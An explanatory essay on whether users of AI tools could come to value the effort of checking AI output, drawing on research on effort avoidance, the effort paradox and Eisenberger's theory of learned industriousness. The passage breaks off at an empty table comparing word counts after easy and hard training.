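# Can people learn to enjoy checking AI output? The effort paradox and learned industriousness

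## What would it mean for checking AI output to be rewarding?

Checking AI output means judging it by one's own reasoning or against independent sources before relying on it. This takes mental effort, which people generally avoid when they can. But millions of people choose to play chess, and experiments going back decades suggest that rewarding effort can make people, and even rats, more willing to work hard at something else. This raises the question of whether users of AI tools could learn to like checking instead of merely putting up with it. The psychology behind the question is well documented, but its application to AI is mostly conjecture.

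Suppose an analyst at a pension fund asks an AI system to summarize a 90-page company report in one page. The summary reads well. It states how much debt the company must repay next year, and the analyst's recommendation depends on that figure. Checking it against the notes to the report would take fifteen dull minutes, and the memo is due at noon. If the analyst uses the figure and it is wrong, that is overreliance, which means accepting wrong AI output that one could have caught.

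The risk is real even with the strongest models. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), gave OpenAI's flagship GPT-6.2 Astra a "hallucination rate" of 59% on a test of factual knowledge, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol 55%. The rate measures how often a model guesses instead of declining to answer when it cannot answer a question correctly, not the share of all its answers that are wrong. The best accuracy on the test in September, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, was 67%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. As a rough estimate, a model with that accuracy and Astra's hallucination rate would get 67 of 100 questions right and about 19 wrong, and would decline the other 14, so a little over a fifth of its answers would be false.

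Summarising a document the model has been given is probably easier than recalling facts, and the analyst's risk is probably well below a fifth. Some errors are hard to see, however, because a reader of the summary has no reason to suspect that a fact is missing. GPT-6.2 Sol dropped 14 points on one of the firm's coding tests because it was more likely than its predecessor to leave out key facts. The guessing rate also doesn't improve with every release. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, but the November figure for Astra's successor was higher than 51%.

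### What thinking costs

Effort is how hard a person works, mentally or physically, towards a goal. Demand is how difficult the task itself is. The 90-page report makes the same demand on a bored analyst as on a keen one, but the two may put very different amounts of effort into it. Psychologists do not agree on how to define mental effort. The definitions collected in *The experience of mental effort during a continuous performance task* range from a broad one, which includes effort that a task draws out of people automatically, to a narrow one, which covers only the feeling of willed exertion. Distinguishing effort from demand matters more here than choosing among those definitions, because much of the evidence does not separate the two.

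Psychologists had long assumed that people avoid mental work much as animals avoid physical work. In *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*, Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010) could find no direct test of this assumption, so they devised one. Forty-three people each chose 500 times between two decks of cards. Each card showed a coloured number. If the number was blue, the player said whether it was below five, and if it was purple, whether it was even. In the easy deck, the colour matched that of the previous card nine times in ten, so players could mostly stay with one rule. In the hard deck, it matched only one time in ten, so they had to keep switching. Nobody told them about the difference. On average, they took 68% of their cards from the easy deck, and 36 of the 43 favoured it.

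Kool and colleagues also ruled out some other explanations for the preference. They told participants that the session would last an hour whatever they did, so there was no point in hurrying. Fourteen people made more mistakes on the easy deck but still chose it 80% of the time, so they probably weren't choosing it to avoid mistakes. Twelve said, even after the experimenters explained the difference, that they had never noticed one deck switched more than the other, and they chose the easy deck 71% of the time. The preference appeared again with mental subtraction, where 16 people picked problems without carrying 73% of the time and none reliably preferred the harder ones. In *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, about 800 people took the easy option 65% of the time.

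The preference for less demanding work weakens when the options are similar in demand. The first experiments in *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making* took each person's skill into account and set the two levels of demand fairly close together. People were roughly indifferent between them, and some leaned towards the harder level.

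A choice between decks shows which one a person prefers, but not by how much. Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013), in *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, measured the strength of the preference in money. They used the N-back, a memory task in which letters appear one at a time and the participant judges whether each matches the letter N places earlier. After practising, participants chose between repeating the 1-back for a smaller sum and repeating a harder version for two dollars. The smaller offer went up or down after each choice, in ever smaller steps, until the person had no preference between the two options. For the 4-back, that offer averaged 98 cents among adults aged 18 to 30, so on average they would have given up just over a dollar to avoid the harder task. Among adults aged 63 to 88 it averaged 40 cents. Pay depended on keeping up the effort, not on accuracy,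 and people gave up more money to avoid harder levels even after Westbrook and colleagues allowed for their poorer scores on those levels.

Some people chose the easy task almost no matter how much more the hard one paid, while others chose the hard one every time. Those who needed less extra pay to choose the hard task scored somewhat higher on need for cognition, a stable tendency to seek out and enjoy hard thinking, but this link accounted for only about a tenth of the variation. *Domain-general cognitive motivation*, a study whose design and analysis reviewers approved in advance, found the same discounting outside memory tasks, when people had to understand speech through noise, and the discount there was steeper at the hardest levels.

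The choices people make, and the price they accept, don't settle how effort feels. *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) pooled 170 studies, covering 358 tasks and 4,670 people in 29 countries. Every study had used the NASA Task Load Index, a short questionnaire about workload. One item, in the wording given in PsyPost's *new study confirms thinking hard feels unpleasant*, asks how hard people had to work to reach their level of performance. Another asks how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed they felt. Ratings on the two items rose and fell together, with a coefficient of 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.96). The researchers tested 15 conditions that might weaken the link, and only one had a significant effect. Effort felt somewhat less unpleasant in studies from Asia than in those from Europe and North America. They concluded that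 mental effort is inherently aversive and warned employers and teachers against assuming that people readily learn to enjoy it, a warning that also applies to attempts to make checking AI output pleasant.

Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026), in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, think the conclusion is premature. Their main objection is that the questionnaire item measures how difficult a task was, not how intensely people thought. It is much less surprising that difficult tasks frustrate people than that thinking is unpleasant. They also doubt that the pooled tasks included thinking that people started on their own. *Dissociations between data-driven and goal-driven effort reports* offers some independent support for this doubt. It found that the effort people felt a task required went with negative feelings, while the effort they chose to give went with positive ones. The objection limits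 what David and colleagues can claim about thinking in general, but their result is probably still a fair guide to checking at work, which an employer or a deadline usually imposes.

### When is a check worth the effort?

If effort is costly, people should spend it where it pays. Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, expressed this idea as a formula. Their subject is cognitive control, the ability to pursue a goal against distraction or habit. A standard example is naming the colour of the letters when the word GREEN appears in red. In their theory the brain compares candidate "control signals", each of which specifies a task and how intensely to work at it, and picks the one with the highest expected value. That value is the expected payoff of the effort minus its cost:

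EVC(signal, state) = Σᵢ Pr(outcomeᵢ | signal, state) × Value(outcomeᵢ) − Cost(signal)

The state is the present situation, including the difficulty of the task and the person's motivation. The sum covers every possible outcome, such as a right answer or an error, and weights each outcome's value by its probability. That value includes the later opportunities the outcome opens up. The cost rises with the signal's intensity, so the best signal is only as strong as the task needs, and for some tasks the best choice is to do nothing. Shenhav and colleagues propose that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex does this calculation, but the theory can apply to checking even if they have the wrong brain region. Frömer, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation*, tested the theory's predictions about behaviour and found that people exert more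 control when the reward for success is larger and when their effort has more influence on whether they get it.

Checking one piece of AI output reduces to a single yes-or-no choice. The reduction that follows is a simplification made for this purpose. It does not come from Shenhav and colleagues, and it rests on no measurements of AI users. Let p be the chance that the output contains an error, d the chance that checking finds it, and V what fixing it is worth to the person. The average gain from a check is then p·d·V. Against it stands c, the cost of the effort. The last quantity, w, is any value that the effort itself has acquired, apart from what it turns up. A person checks when

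p·d·V + w > c

With the invented values c = 1, d = 0.6 and V = 10, a check gains 6p on average, and the person checks when p exceeds (1 − w)/6.

| Value of the effort itself (w) | The person checks when the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7% |
| 0.5 | 8.3% |
| 0.8 | 3.3% |
| 1 | 0%: every item that could be wrong |

Suppose 5% of the analyst's summaries contain an error. When w is zero, a check has an expected benefit of 0.3 but takes effort valued at 1, so the analyst skips it. Checking 100 summaries would catch three of the five expected errors, a benefit of 30 for effort valued at 100. Overreliance can therefore be a sensible choice given the analyst's own payoffs, rather than a result of laziness or misplaced trust. When w is 0.8, the same check is worth 1.1, so the analyst makes it.

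The analyst's decision to check depends on their own payoffs, which is one reason to worry about the outcome. If a wrong figure would cost the fund's pensioners 100 and the analyst only 10, the analyst stops checking once the chance of error falls to 16.7%, while a person who bore the whole loss would keep checking until it fell to 1.7%. The threshold also rises when errors are harder to find. If d is halved, as might happen with a summary that leaves something out, an analyst who doesn't enjoy checking does it only when the chance of error is above a third. The analyst also acts on a guess at p rather than its true value, and a well-written page may make that guess too low.

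As models improve, the expected gain from catching errors shrinks with p, but checking the notes still takes fifteen minutes. Someone with w at zero therefore stops checking once errors become uncommon, long before they disappear. An employer can help by raising V with penalties, and a designer can help by linking each figure to its source, which lowers c. But w is the only term on the benefit side that does not shrink as models improve, which is the main reason to ask whether anyone can raise it.

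### Checking that people tolerate and checking that rewards them

When w is below c, the effort of checking is a net burden, which people tolerate if the expected benefit of catching an error makes up the difference. When w is above c, checking is rewarding in itself. A person would then look up the debt figure even if they knew it was right, much as people finish a crossword although the newspaper will print the solution the next day.

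A rise in w can increase checking well before w reaches c, so a count of checks cannot establish that anyone has come to like checking. At w = 0.8, the analyst's threshold is a fifth of what it was, and a manager who counted checks would see a large improvement. But the analyst would still find each check a chore on balance, and would stop checking if the error rate fell to 3%.

Rewarding people for checking blurs the distinction too. One suggestion in Radboud University's account of the 2024 meta-analysis is to reward users of demanding products with game elements, such as visual effects or noises. Such rewards add to the benefit of checking while they last, but unless they also raise w, people stop checking when the rewards end. Robert Eisenberger's theory of learned industriousness addresses whether reward can raise w. According to the theory, effort becomes less unpleasant when reward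 follows it, and people then make an effort more readily in other tasks.

The experiments on the cost of effort are less direct evidence about the inequality than they seem, because a choice between tasks depends only on the gap between c and w. Someone who picks the harder deck may enjoy the work or may simply find it easy. *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice* addresses this ambiguity. Most participants strongly preferred the easy task, but some sometimes chose the difficult one, especially when the reward for it rose. How much the difficult task actually slowed them down predicted these choices, which looks more like a low c than a high w.

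The pricing method of Westbrook and colleagues also could not have detected a w above c. The offer for the 1-back started at one dollar and could rise only to just under two, so a person who would have chosen the 4-back at equal pay appears in the data as indifferent to effort. These studies can all still fairly be read as showing that most people have w below c on tasks somebody else gives them. But they leave open whether w can ever exceed c, and the place to look is among the exceptions that make up the effort paradox, the finding that people avoid effort but also sometimes value it or what it produces.

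## When do people value effort instead of avoiding it?

Mountaineers prize a climb because it is hard, and animals of many species will work for food even when identical food is available without work. *The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018) collects exceptions like these to the rule that people avoid effort. It sorts them by whether the effort or its product gains value, and by whether this happens after the effort, during it, or while the person is still deciding whether to make it. People decide whether to check AI output before doing any of the work, and with a good model most checks find no errors. Value that depends on the result, or that arrives only afterwards, may therefore do little to motivate checking.

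### Most of the effects concern the product

The review covers twelve theories and effects, of which these seven matter most for checking.

| Effect | What happens | What gains value | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort justification | People like a group or object more if they worked hard to get it | The product | Afterwards |
| IKEA effect | People value things they have successfully built above identical ready-made ones | The product | Afterwards |
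| Contrast effect | A reward seems better after the unpleasant state that effort produces | The product | Afterwards |
| Martyrdom effect | People give more to a cause when raising the money is hard | Both | Beforehand |
| Need for cognition | Some people tend to seek out and enjoy hard thinking | Both | During and beforehand |
| Flow | People absorbed in a demanding activity enjoy it | The effort itself | During |
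| Learned industriousness | Effort becomes less unpleasant, or even rewarding, because reward has often followed it | The effort itself | During and beforehand |

Of the twelve explanations, seven concern only the value people place on the product of effort, and all seven take effect after the effort is over. Three concern both the product and the effort, and only flow and learned industriousness concern the effort alone.

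Effort justification is the oldest of these findings. People who worked hard to get into a group like it more than people who got into the same group easily. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. People cannot undo the work they have done, so they decide that what they got for it must be good. The effect weakens when they receive a large enough incentive, because they can then see the incentive as the reason for their effort.

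In 2012, Norton, Mochon and Ariely gave the name "IKEA effect" to people's willingness to pay more for an object they built themselves than for the same object built by an expert. In standard economics, having to assemble a product should lower its price. The effect occurs only when people build the object successfully, however, and an analyst who checks a summary has not made it. Whether people grow attached to AI output they have worked on is a separate question.

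Dissonance can't be the whole explanation. Rats lick more eagerly at food that followed hard work than at identical food that followed easy work, and researchers have found similar preferences in pigeons, starlings and even locusts, which are unlikely to be justifying their effort to themselves. Animal researchers therefore favour an explanation based on contrast, in which effort puts the animal in a bad state and the food seems better by comparison.

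The martyrdom effect is more relevant to checking, because it works before anyone has made an effort. People donate more to a cancer charity when the fundraiser is a five-mile run than when it is a picnic. Making the run longer seems to matter little, so Inzlicht and colleagues suspect that people respond to whether there is any effort, not to how much. People are also less likely to join a hard fundraiser when an easy way to support the same cause is in plain view. Nobody has shown that this holds for checking, but if it does, people would be less likely to check an AI summary, because they can always take the easy option of believing it.

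### Why the difference matters for checking

Inzlicht and colleagues express the two kinds of value as two changes to the formula for the expected value of effort. In the version that concerns the product, effort adds a bonus to the outcome in proportion to the outcome's own value:

Value(outcome) becomes Value(outcome) × (1 + k × effort)

Here k is how much weight a person gives to the effort they have made. The bonus works in both directions, so success is sweeter after hard work and failure more bitter. In the version that concerns the effort itself, the effort carries its own reward and its own cost, whatever comes of it:

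Value(effort) = Reward(effort) − Cost(effort)

In the inequality for checking, that last difference is w − c. Adding the product bonus to the same inequality, with e for the effort that a check takes, gives

p·d·V·(1 + k·e) + w > c

This extension is as untested as the inequality itself, but it shows a large practical difference between the two kinds of value. The product bonus multiplies V, the value of fixing an error, so it counts only when the check finds an error. The table uses the same invented values as before (c = 1, d = 0.6, V = 10) and gives the minimum that each kind of value must contribute on its own for the person to check.

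| Chance of error | How many times its original worth a caught error must reach | Or the value the effort itself must have (w) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| 5% | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| 1% | 16.7 | 0.94 |

An analyst could plausibly value a caught error nearly twice as much for having worked to catch it, but not seventeen times as much. The value of the effort itself never has to exceed 1, however good the model becomes. Most of the effects in the review are therefore of little use for making checking attractive, and Inzlicht and colleagues say that the evidence for valuing effort itself is thinner than the evidence for valuing its products.

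### A mug and 270 stairs

How effort affects the value of an outcome also depends on whether the effort lies ahead or has already been made. Marcowski, Białaszek and Winkielman (2025) tested this in *Effort Can Have Positive, Negative, and Nonmonotonic Impacts on Outcome Value*. They had 91 people choose repeatedly between a mug worth 15 zloty, about four dollars, and a sum of money. The mug was paired with a climb of 45, 75, 115, 175 or 270 stairs, and the money with none. The computer adjusted the sum after each choice, much as in the study by Westbrook and colleagues. Some participants read that they could get the mug by climbing the stairs. Others read that they already owned it because they had climbed them.

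Everyone first made these choices about an imaginary mug, money and stairs. Two to three weeks later, some of them made the choices for real. They climbed 270 steps on a stair machine, saw the mug, and knew that they would receive the result of one of their choices. In this group, more stairs made people less likely to choose the mug when the climb was still to come (a slope of −0.20, 95% confidence interval −0.31 to −0.08), but more likely to choose it when the climb was already done (0.10, interval 0.01 to 0.19). When everything was imaginary, more stairs made people less likely to choose the mug in both cases.

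The reversal is the main result, but its positive half is weak. The positive slope is half as steep as the negative one, and its interval almost touches zero. All the participants in the real condition had climbed the same 270 steps once, before they knew what the steps were for. The experimenters told them afterwards how many of the steps, such as 45, had been for a mug, so they had no memory of climbing for it. Still, the positive effect is in the same direction as the older findings, and the negative effect fits the experiments on avoiding demand. If people facing a climb foresaw that it would make them value the mug more, they did not act on it. An analyst deciding whether to open the notes to a company report is in the same position, with the effort still ahead.

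People differed in how the number of stairs changed the mug's value to them. Marcowski and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's choices. When the climb was still ahead, 41% of the curves fell throughout and 8% rose throughout. When the climb was over, 25% fell and 16% rose. The remaining curves changed direction, some rising with a little effort and falling with a lot. Of the people in this experiment, the 8% most resemble someone who would check AI output for its own sake. But the curves don't distinguish people who enjoy climbing from those who want the exercise, a difference that Marcowski and colleagues chose to leave out of their model.

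An experiment with brain recordings separates the two kinds of value more clearly. In *Effort produces after-effects costly for others but valued for self*, Zheng and Tang (2026) asked 40 people to press a button rapidly with the little finger of their weaker hand, at between 10% and 90% of their personal maximum. A successful effort gave an even chance of winning up to one yuan, sometimes for the participant and sometimes for an anonymous stranger. The researchers measured the reward positivity, an electrical brain response to feedback that is larger for better outcomes. When participants could win a large prize for themselves, the response tended to grow with prior effort, though this trend fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). When the large prize was for a stranger, the response shrank with prior effort (p = 0.004). When the prize was small, effort made no difference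 to the response.

The participants also rated how much they liked each level of effort, and they liked the higher levels less, especially when working for the stranger. The effort that seemed to make the prize more valuable was itself less pleasant. The difference between working for oneself and for others also matters because most people who check AI output at work do it mainly for somebody else. If the pattern carries over from finger presses to reading footnotes, which is a guess, the analyst's effort on behalf of the pensioners would make catching an error somewhat less rewarding.

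Effort does not reliably make even one's own rewards more valuable. In *The Effect of Perceived Effort on Reward Valuation*, a test of effort justification, people who did a harder task did not show a significantly larger reward positivity than people who did an easier one. The two groups rated the difficulty of their tasks 4.56 and 3.70 on average, so the difference in effort may have been too small to reveal an effect. Among people who did the harder task, those who felt they had worked more did show a larger reward positivity. Effort may have raised the value of the reward, or people who cared more about the reward may have tried harder.

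### People who value the effort itself

Some of the evidence that people can value effort itself is anecdotal, such as reports from mountaineers and endurance athletes that difficulty is the point of their sport. Better evidence comes from experiments on learned industriousness, which reward rats and children for working hard, and from research on need for cognition.

Need for cognition predicted people's choices only weakly in the pricing experiment of Westbrook and colleagues. The trait also doesn't separate valuing effort from valuing its results, since someone who loves hard problems may love solving them more than working on them.

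The proposal about checking depends most on where the trait comes from. If it is fixed, a tool can at best identify the minority who would enjoy checking. Inzlicht and colleagues think its origins are unclear, but they name a person's history of learning as one plausible source, along with tolerance of frustration and a culture that prizes hard work. If learning does shape the trait, experience might change people's scores, though their stability suggests it would take a lot of experience.

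People in flow are fully immersed in a demanding activity and feel energised by it, so the pleasure comes during the work. But this is only indirect evidence of a taste for effort, because they enjoy the whole activity and effort is one part of it. It is also hard to picture fifteen minutes of matching a debt figure to a footnote as immersive, although checking a proof or hunting for a bug might be.

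Newer research, such as *Experimental Evidence That Exerting Effort Increases Meaning* (Campbell, Wang and Inzlicht, 2025), links effort to meaning. *Why a work challenge is a good thing*, by Campbell, Chung and Inzlicht, describes preliminary research in which people found more meaning in more challenging tasks, but only up to a point. In *Effortful leisure is a source of meaning in everyday life*, Campbell, Depow and colleagues (2025) drew on five studies of 2,569 people to argue that demanding pastimes could supply some of the purpose people now get from their jobs.

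People also differ in how meaningful they find effort. *Meaningfulness of Effort* measured this tendency in 3,323 people, including students and military veterans, and found a stable trait that is distinct from need for cognition, the enjoyment of thinking. The trait is part of conscientiousness, the broad tendency to be organised and diligent. This is encouraging for checking AI output, because a conscientious person who doesn't enjoy thinking can still find a dull check meaningful.

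However, people can find effort meaningful without enjoying it. Winkielman and Jasko (2026), in *The Value of Effort in Actions and Thoughts*, separate the value of an effort from how it feels at the time, and argue that people can value difficulty for how it serves their long-term goals even when it reduces their present pleasure. Someone who finds checking meaningful could have a high w and check nearly everything without enjoying it. An employer might be content with that, but it would not show whether people can come to like checking.

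### Is there a paradox at all?

*Effort paradox redux* (Inzlicht, Campbell and Saunders, 2025) proposes three ways to resolve the effort paradox. Under two of them, effort would only appear to be valuable.

According to one explanation, misattribution, people feel good about an outcome, such as reaching a summit, and mistakenly credit the effort that led to it. The formulas in the 2018 review suggest a way to test this. Pleasure from the outcome should grow with the prize and shrink when success is unlikely, while pleasure in the effort should be there regardless. Zheng and Tang found that effort changed the brain's response only when the prize was large, as misattribution would predict. This is weak evidence, because the study covered physical effort in 40 people.

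Another resolution is that people who seek effort are simply maximising reward. Under the law of least work, people and animals learn to choose the easier option when rewards are equal, so someone who picks a harder one must be getting something more from it, such as pride or relief from boredom. This is probably true in many cases, but it is nearly impossible to refute unless its defenders name the extra reward in advance, because they can propose a hidden reward for any effort a person chooses. It is also compatible with effort itself becoming rewarding, as the theory of learned industriousness holds.

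The remaining proposal is that people both dislike and value effort because the dislike stops them from exhausting themselves and the value stops them from doing too little. Boredom is some evidence for the second part. According to *Do humans prefer cognitive effort over doing nothing*, people also find too little effort unpleasant, and many go to great lengths to escape having nothing to do. But boredom could push people towards anything more engaging, including an easy game, so it does not establish that they want effort itself.

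A fourth argument came out in February 2026. *Do people really avoid effort?*, by Nathalie André with Roy Baumeister, Guido Gendolla and Michel Audiffren, treats effort as a neutral cost, like money. People don't hate spending money, but they hate wasting it, and André et al. (2026) think effort works the same way. The paper is an opinion piece that reinterprets earlier research, and André's essay based on it appears in Neuroscience News' *Humans Avoid Wasted Effort Rather Than Exertion*. The idea isn't new, since *Interest and effort in learning and performance* contains a similar claim about students, but André et al. defend it most fully.

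Infants exert effort freely, and ten-month-olds try harder at a problem after watching an adult persist at a difficult task. Children of about six smile more after succeeding at a hard task than at an easy one. Adults and animals prefer the easier option when the rewards are equal, but this preference disappears once the benefits justify the work.

These findings do not rule out that effort is unpleasant. The children smile after they succeed, so their pleasure may come from the success. The infant findings suggest that people do not start out disliking effort, but they could still learn to dislike it by adulthood. People would choose the easier of two equally paid tasks whether they found effort painful or were neutral about it, so the card-deck results of Kool and colleagues fit either view. The link that David and colleagues found between hard work and frustration is more of a problem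 for André et al., although Grund and colleagues' doubts about the questionnaire offer a partial answer. Otto et al. (2026) point out that cognitive neuroscience has no agreed account of where the costs of mental effort come from, and the dispute over whether those costs are neutral or painful is likely to continue until it does.

### What each answer would mean for someone checking AI output

What follows is conjecture, since none of these accounts was developed with AI in mind. If people misattribute their pleasure, then w is an illusion. In that case, an analyst who seems to enjoy checking really enjoys catching errors, and the enjoyment will fade as the model makes fewer of them. A tool could prolong it for a while by making each catch more satisfying, but that raises V, which has little effect when errors are rare, as the table above shows.

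Under the reward-maximising account, people may still have reasons to check AI output as models improve. An analyst who opens the notes to check the debt figure may also learn something about the company, or have a break from approving documents. These ordinary rewards don't depend on there being an error, so they belong to w in the inequality and don't shrink as models improve. The practical advice would be to identify and protect these rewards, because on this account people will stop checking without them.

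If people are drawn to effort because it prevents idleness, checking should appeal most to those who have too little to do. Someone who spends the day clicking "approve" on AI documents might welcome a hard check more than an analyst with a memo due at noon. But this desire for effort is unrelated to the chance of error, and a crossword would satisfy it as well as checking a footnote would.

André's practical suggestion, to help people see their tasks as more justified and useful, seems the easiest to apply. But with a 5% chance of error and a 60% chance of finding it, 97 checks in 100 find nothing, and an analyst could reasonably regard all 97 as wasted. *Interest and effort in learning and performance* reports that students often take their own effort as a sign that they are learning badly or lack ability, so a hard check may feel wasted even when it is going well. A tool could explain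 that a clean check is still useful because it lowers the chance that the figure is wrong from 5% to about 2%. At an error rate of 1%, the same check lowers it to 0.4%. Unless the figure is very important, it would be hard to honestly convince the analyst that this was worth fifteen minutes.

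## How is reward supposed to make effort less unpleasant?

As errors become rarer, it gets harder to persuade the analyst that a check was worth making when it found nothing. The theory in *Learned Industriousness* (Eisenberger, 1992) doesn't depend on persuasion, because it concerns how the work itself feels. The evidence for it comes from rats, schoolchildren, students and a few psychiatric patients, and applying the theory to checking AI output is conjecture.

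### How effort could acquire value

Eisenberger assumes that hard work feels much the same whether a rat is pushing a stiff lever or a student is doing a long sum, and whether the task demands force, speed, accuracy or many repetitions. In his theory, when reward repeatedly follows hard work, the sensation of working hard becomes rewarding too (a secondary reinforcer, like money). This offsets part of the unpleasantness, and because other hard work produces a similar sensation, it becomes less unpleasant as well.

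Reward for easy work has the opposite effect, attaching value to low effort and taking some away from high effort. On this theory, someone who regularly gets good results for very little work, as many AI users do, would come to find hard work more unpleasant.

The law of least work, which Clark Hull formalized in 1943, applies only when the rewards are equal. Eisenberger accepts the law but points out that tasks outside the laboratory rarely bring equal rewards. More work usually brings more reward, and the law doesn't specify how much extra work a given reward is worth. In later models, people weigh the reward against the unpleasantness of the work, but that unpleasantness is fixed. In Eisenberger's theory, it depends on how effort has been rewarded in the past.

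Eisenberger, however, expects a trained animal to still prefer the easier of two equally rewarded tasks, only less strongly than before. In the inequality for checking, this means reward brings w closer to c but not past it, so the analyst would check more often without coming to like it.

Eisenberger goes a little further when he suggests that a childhood full of rewards for hard work might produce a lasting preference for keeping busy. Questionnaires and case studies of exceptionally hard-working employees found that almost all had grown up this way. This is weak evidence, since parents who reward hard work may also pass on their diligence in other ways.

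### Stiff levers, hard anagrams and cheating

In 1967, Wenrich and colleagues fed one group of rats after every trip down a runway and another after every fifteenth trip. Both groups then learned to press a lever that gave food on every press. When the food stopped, the rats that had made fifteen trips for each meal pressed more than the others. In 1976, McCuller, Wong and Amsel reversed the order of the tasks and found the same effect. Rats that had pressed a lever fifteen times for each meal later ran faster in a runway that no longer had food in it.

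The fifteen-trip rats had worked harder, but they had also got used to running without finding anything. Eisenberger and three colleagues therefore changed how hard rats had to press instead of how often. Rats on a stiff lever sometimes pressed too weakly to earn food, so they could make more presses per pellet than rats on a light one. To remove this difference, the researchers paired each stiff-lever rat with a light-lever rat and added the first rat's failed presses to the number the second had to make. The stiff-lever rats later shuttled along a runway at a much higher rate than the light-lever rats after the food stopped. In a related experiment, stiff-lever rats also did so while the food continued.

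With people, the researchers also had to allow for success, since succeeding at anything might make a person keener to go on. In 1980, Eisenberger and Leonard gave some college students hard anagrams and compared them with a yoked control group, whose members succeeded and failed in the same order but succeeded only at easy anagrams. Whenever a student in the first group solved a hard anagram, a partner in the yoked group got an easy one. Whenever the first student failed, the partner got one with no solution. The hard-anagram students then kept trying for longer than the yoked students at picture puzzles that had no solution.

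Some of that gap could be due to discouragement in the yoked group, who had never solved their difficult anagrams. But *The Effects of Effort Training Over Time Using Two Different Training Methods* (Ferer, 1987) notes that the hard-anagram students also persisted longer than students who had worked on easy anagrams.

Persisting with an impossible puzzle is different from choosing harder work. Other experiments measured that choice directly. In one, rats could press hard for two pellets or lightly for one. Some then spent time in a runway where they had to make five round trips for each pellet. Others made one trip per pellet, and yoked rats got free pellets at the same moments. Back at the levers, only the five-trip rats chose the hard press more often than before, and they kept doing so for all 12 test sessions.

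Eisenberger, Mitchell and Masterson (1985), in *Effort Training Increases Generalized Self-Control*, tried something similar with second- and third-grade pupils. The children could copy nonsense words for a larger sum of money or wait for a smaller one. Over several days, the experimenters paid some children for high performance in counting objects, remembering pictures and matching shapes, and others for low performance in the same tasks. Afterwards, only the children paid for high performance chose copying more often than before. Their choice resembles the analyst's because copying nonsense words is dull but within anyone's ability, and it pays more than avoiding the work.

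The experiments on cheating also involve a tempting shortcut. In 1983, Eisenberger and Masterson gave one group of students hard maths problems and picture comparisons, a second group easy versions, and a third group no training. All three groups then tried anagrams that were almost impossible to solve in the time allowed. After each anagram, the students saw the answer and marked whether they had found it themselves. Most cheated, but those who had done the hard problems claimed fewer solutions.

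In a later study, Eisenberger and Shank sorted students by their work ethic. Without training, students with a weak work ethic held out about half as long before cheating as those with a strong one. Hard training made these students hold out much longer and had no reliable effect on the others. If this carried over to AI, training would help most with the people least inclined to check. But the students knew they were cheating, whereas an analyst who believes a summary may not see skipping the check as a temptation to resist.

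Some of the most practical experiments were very small. In *Transfer of persistence across behaviors*, Eisenberger (1979) studied 12 depressed psychiatric patients and 11 pupils with learning disabilities. Some patients got a ward attendant's approval only after finishing four or five chores, and others after each one. The first group later spent longer sorting cards for a psychologist. Their advantage lasted through four sessions, though their sorting time fell with each session. Pupils who had to get more words right for each reward later worked longer at maths and handwriting. With 12 patients in three groups, one or two unusual people could have changed the result considerably.

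These experiments recorded how fast participants worked, how long they kept going or which option they chose, but did not establish how the work felt. A child who starts choosing the copying may find it less dull than before, or may find it just as dull but be more willing to do it for the money.

### When does the training carry over?

Rewarding effort would be of limited use if it affected only the rewarded task. In near transfer, the effect carries over to the same task without reward, and in far transfer, it carries over to an unrelated task. Most of the early experiments tested far transfer, and Eisenberger's theory includes several conditions that should strengthen it.

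The effect of the training depends partly on how similar the later task is, because the value people learn to place on effort is partly tied to the setting. In a 1983 experiment, two experimenters took turns showing students pairs of cartoons. One always asked for five differences between the drawings and the other for one. Students then wrote a longer and better essay if the experimenter who had asked for five differences assigned it. By analogy, a person who has learned to check one AI tool's output might not bother to check another's.

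Training on varied tasks should help too, because it ties effort to more kinds of situation. Students who trained on a mixture of anagrams, maths and picture problems wrote longer and better essays than students who did the same number of problems of one kind.

A shared label can also connect tasks that look different. Eisenberger paid children for remembering pictures, and taught one group to say that trying hard made them good at "remembering pictures" and another to say that it made them good at "all my school work". The second group later chose more of the dull copying than the first. A label such as "checking what I rely on" might do the same for AI users, though none of these studies tested labels with adults.

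The kind of effort that is rewarded matters as well. Pupils who earned points for reading accurately later produced more accurate drawings and stories, while those who earned points for reading fast wrote their stories faster. Rewarding people for the number of checks they complete might therefore teach them to hurry.

Animals and people who earned a reward only some of the time usually persist longer after the rewards stop than those who earned one every time. Eisenberger's explanation is that occasional reward makes them do more work for each reward, so more effort becomes associated with it. *Affective–associative two-process theory* describes another explanation, based on expectation, in which someone used to occasional rewards needs more unrewarded attempts to discover that they have ended. However, people learn a behaviour more slowly when it is rewarded only occasionally. *Working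 Memory and Reinforcement Schedule Jointly Determine Reinforcement Learning in Children* suggests rewarding every correct response at first and then very gradually rewarding fewer.

Most of the experiments with students tested them right after one short training session. Experiments on rats suggest that the amount of training matters. Rats that had to gnaw their daily food through wire mesh later ran more in an empty runway than rats that ate from the cage floor, but this happened after 27 days of such feeding and not after nine.

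Ferer's thesis, a test from outside Eisenberger's group, gave 96 Grade 8 pupils two training sessions on consecutive days. In one session, each pupil did sums, map searches and word puzzles that were all easy or all hard. In the other, every pupil did shape puzzles, taking the hard ones from one folder and the easy ones from another. Each pupil then wrote an opinion on how teachers could get students to work harder, using a question sheet from one of the folders. The hard tasks clearly demanded more, since pupils needed about 23 minutes for the hard set of sums, map searches and word puzzles and eight for the easy set.

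The training had no statistically significant effect once Ferer analysed the length and quality of the opinions together. Pupils whose sheet came from a folder that had held only hard problems tended to write worse opinions than those whose folder had held only easy ones (p = 0.08). The theory predicts the opposite. The table compares the pupils' word counts, averaged over session order, with those from Eisenberger's studies of college students.

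| Training | Words written after easy training | Words written after hard training |
|---|---|---|
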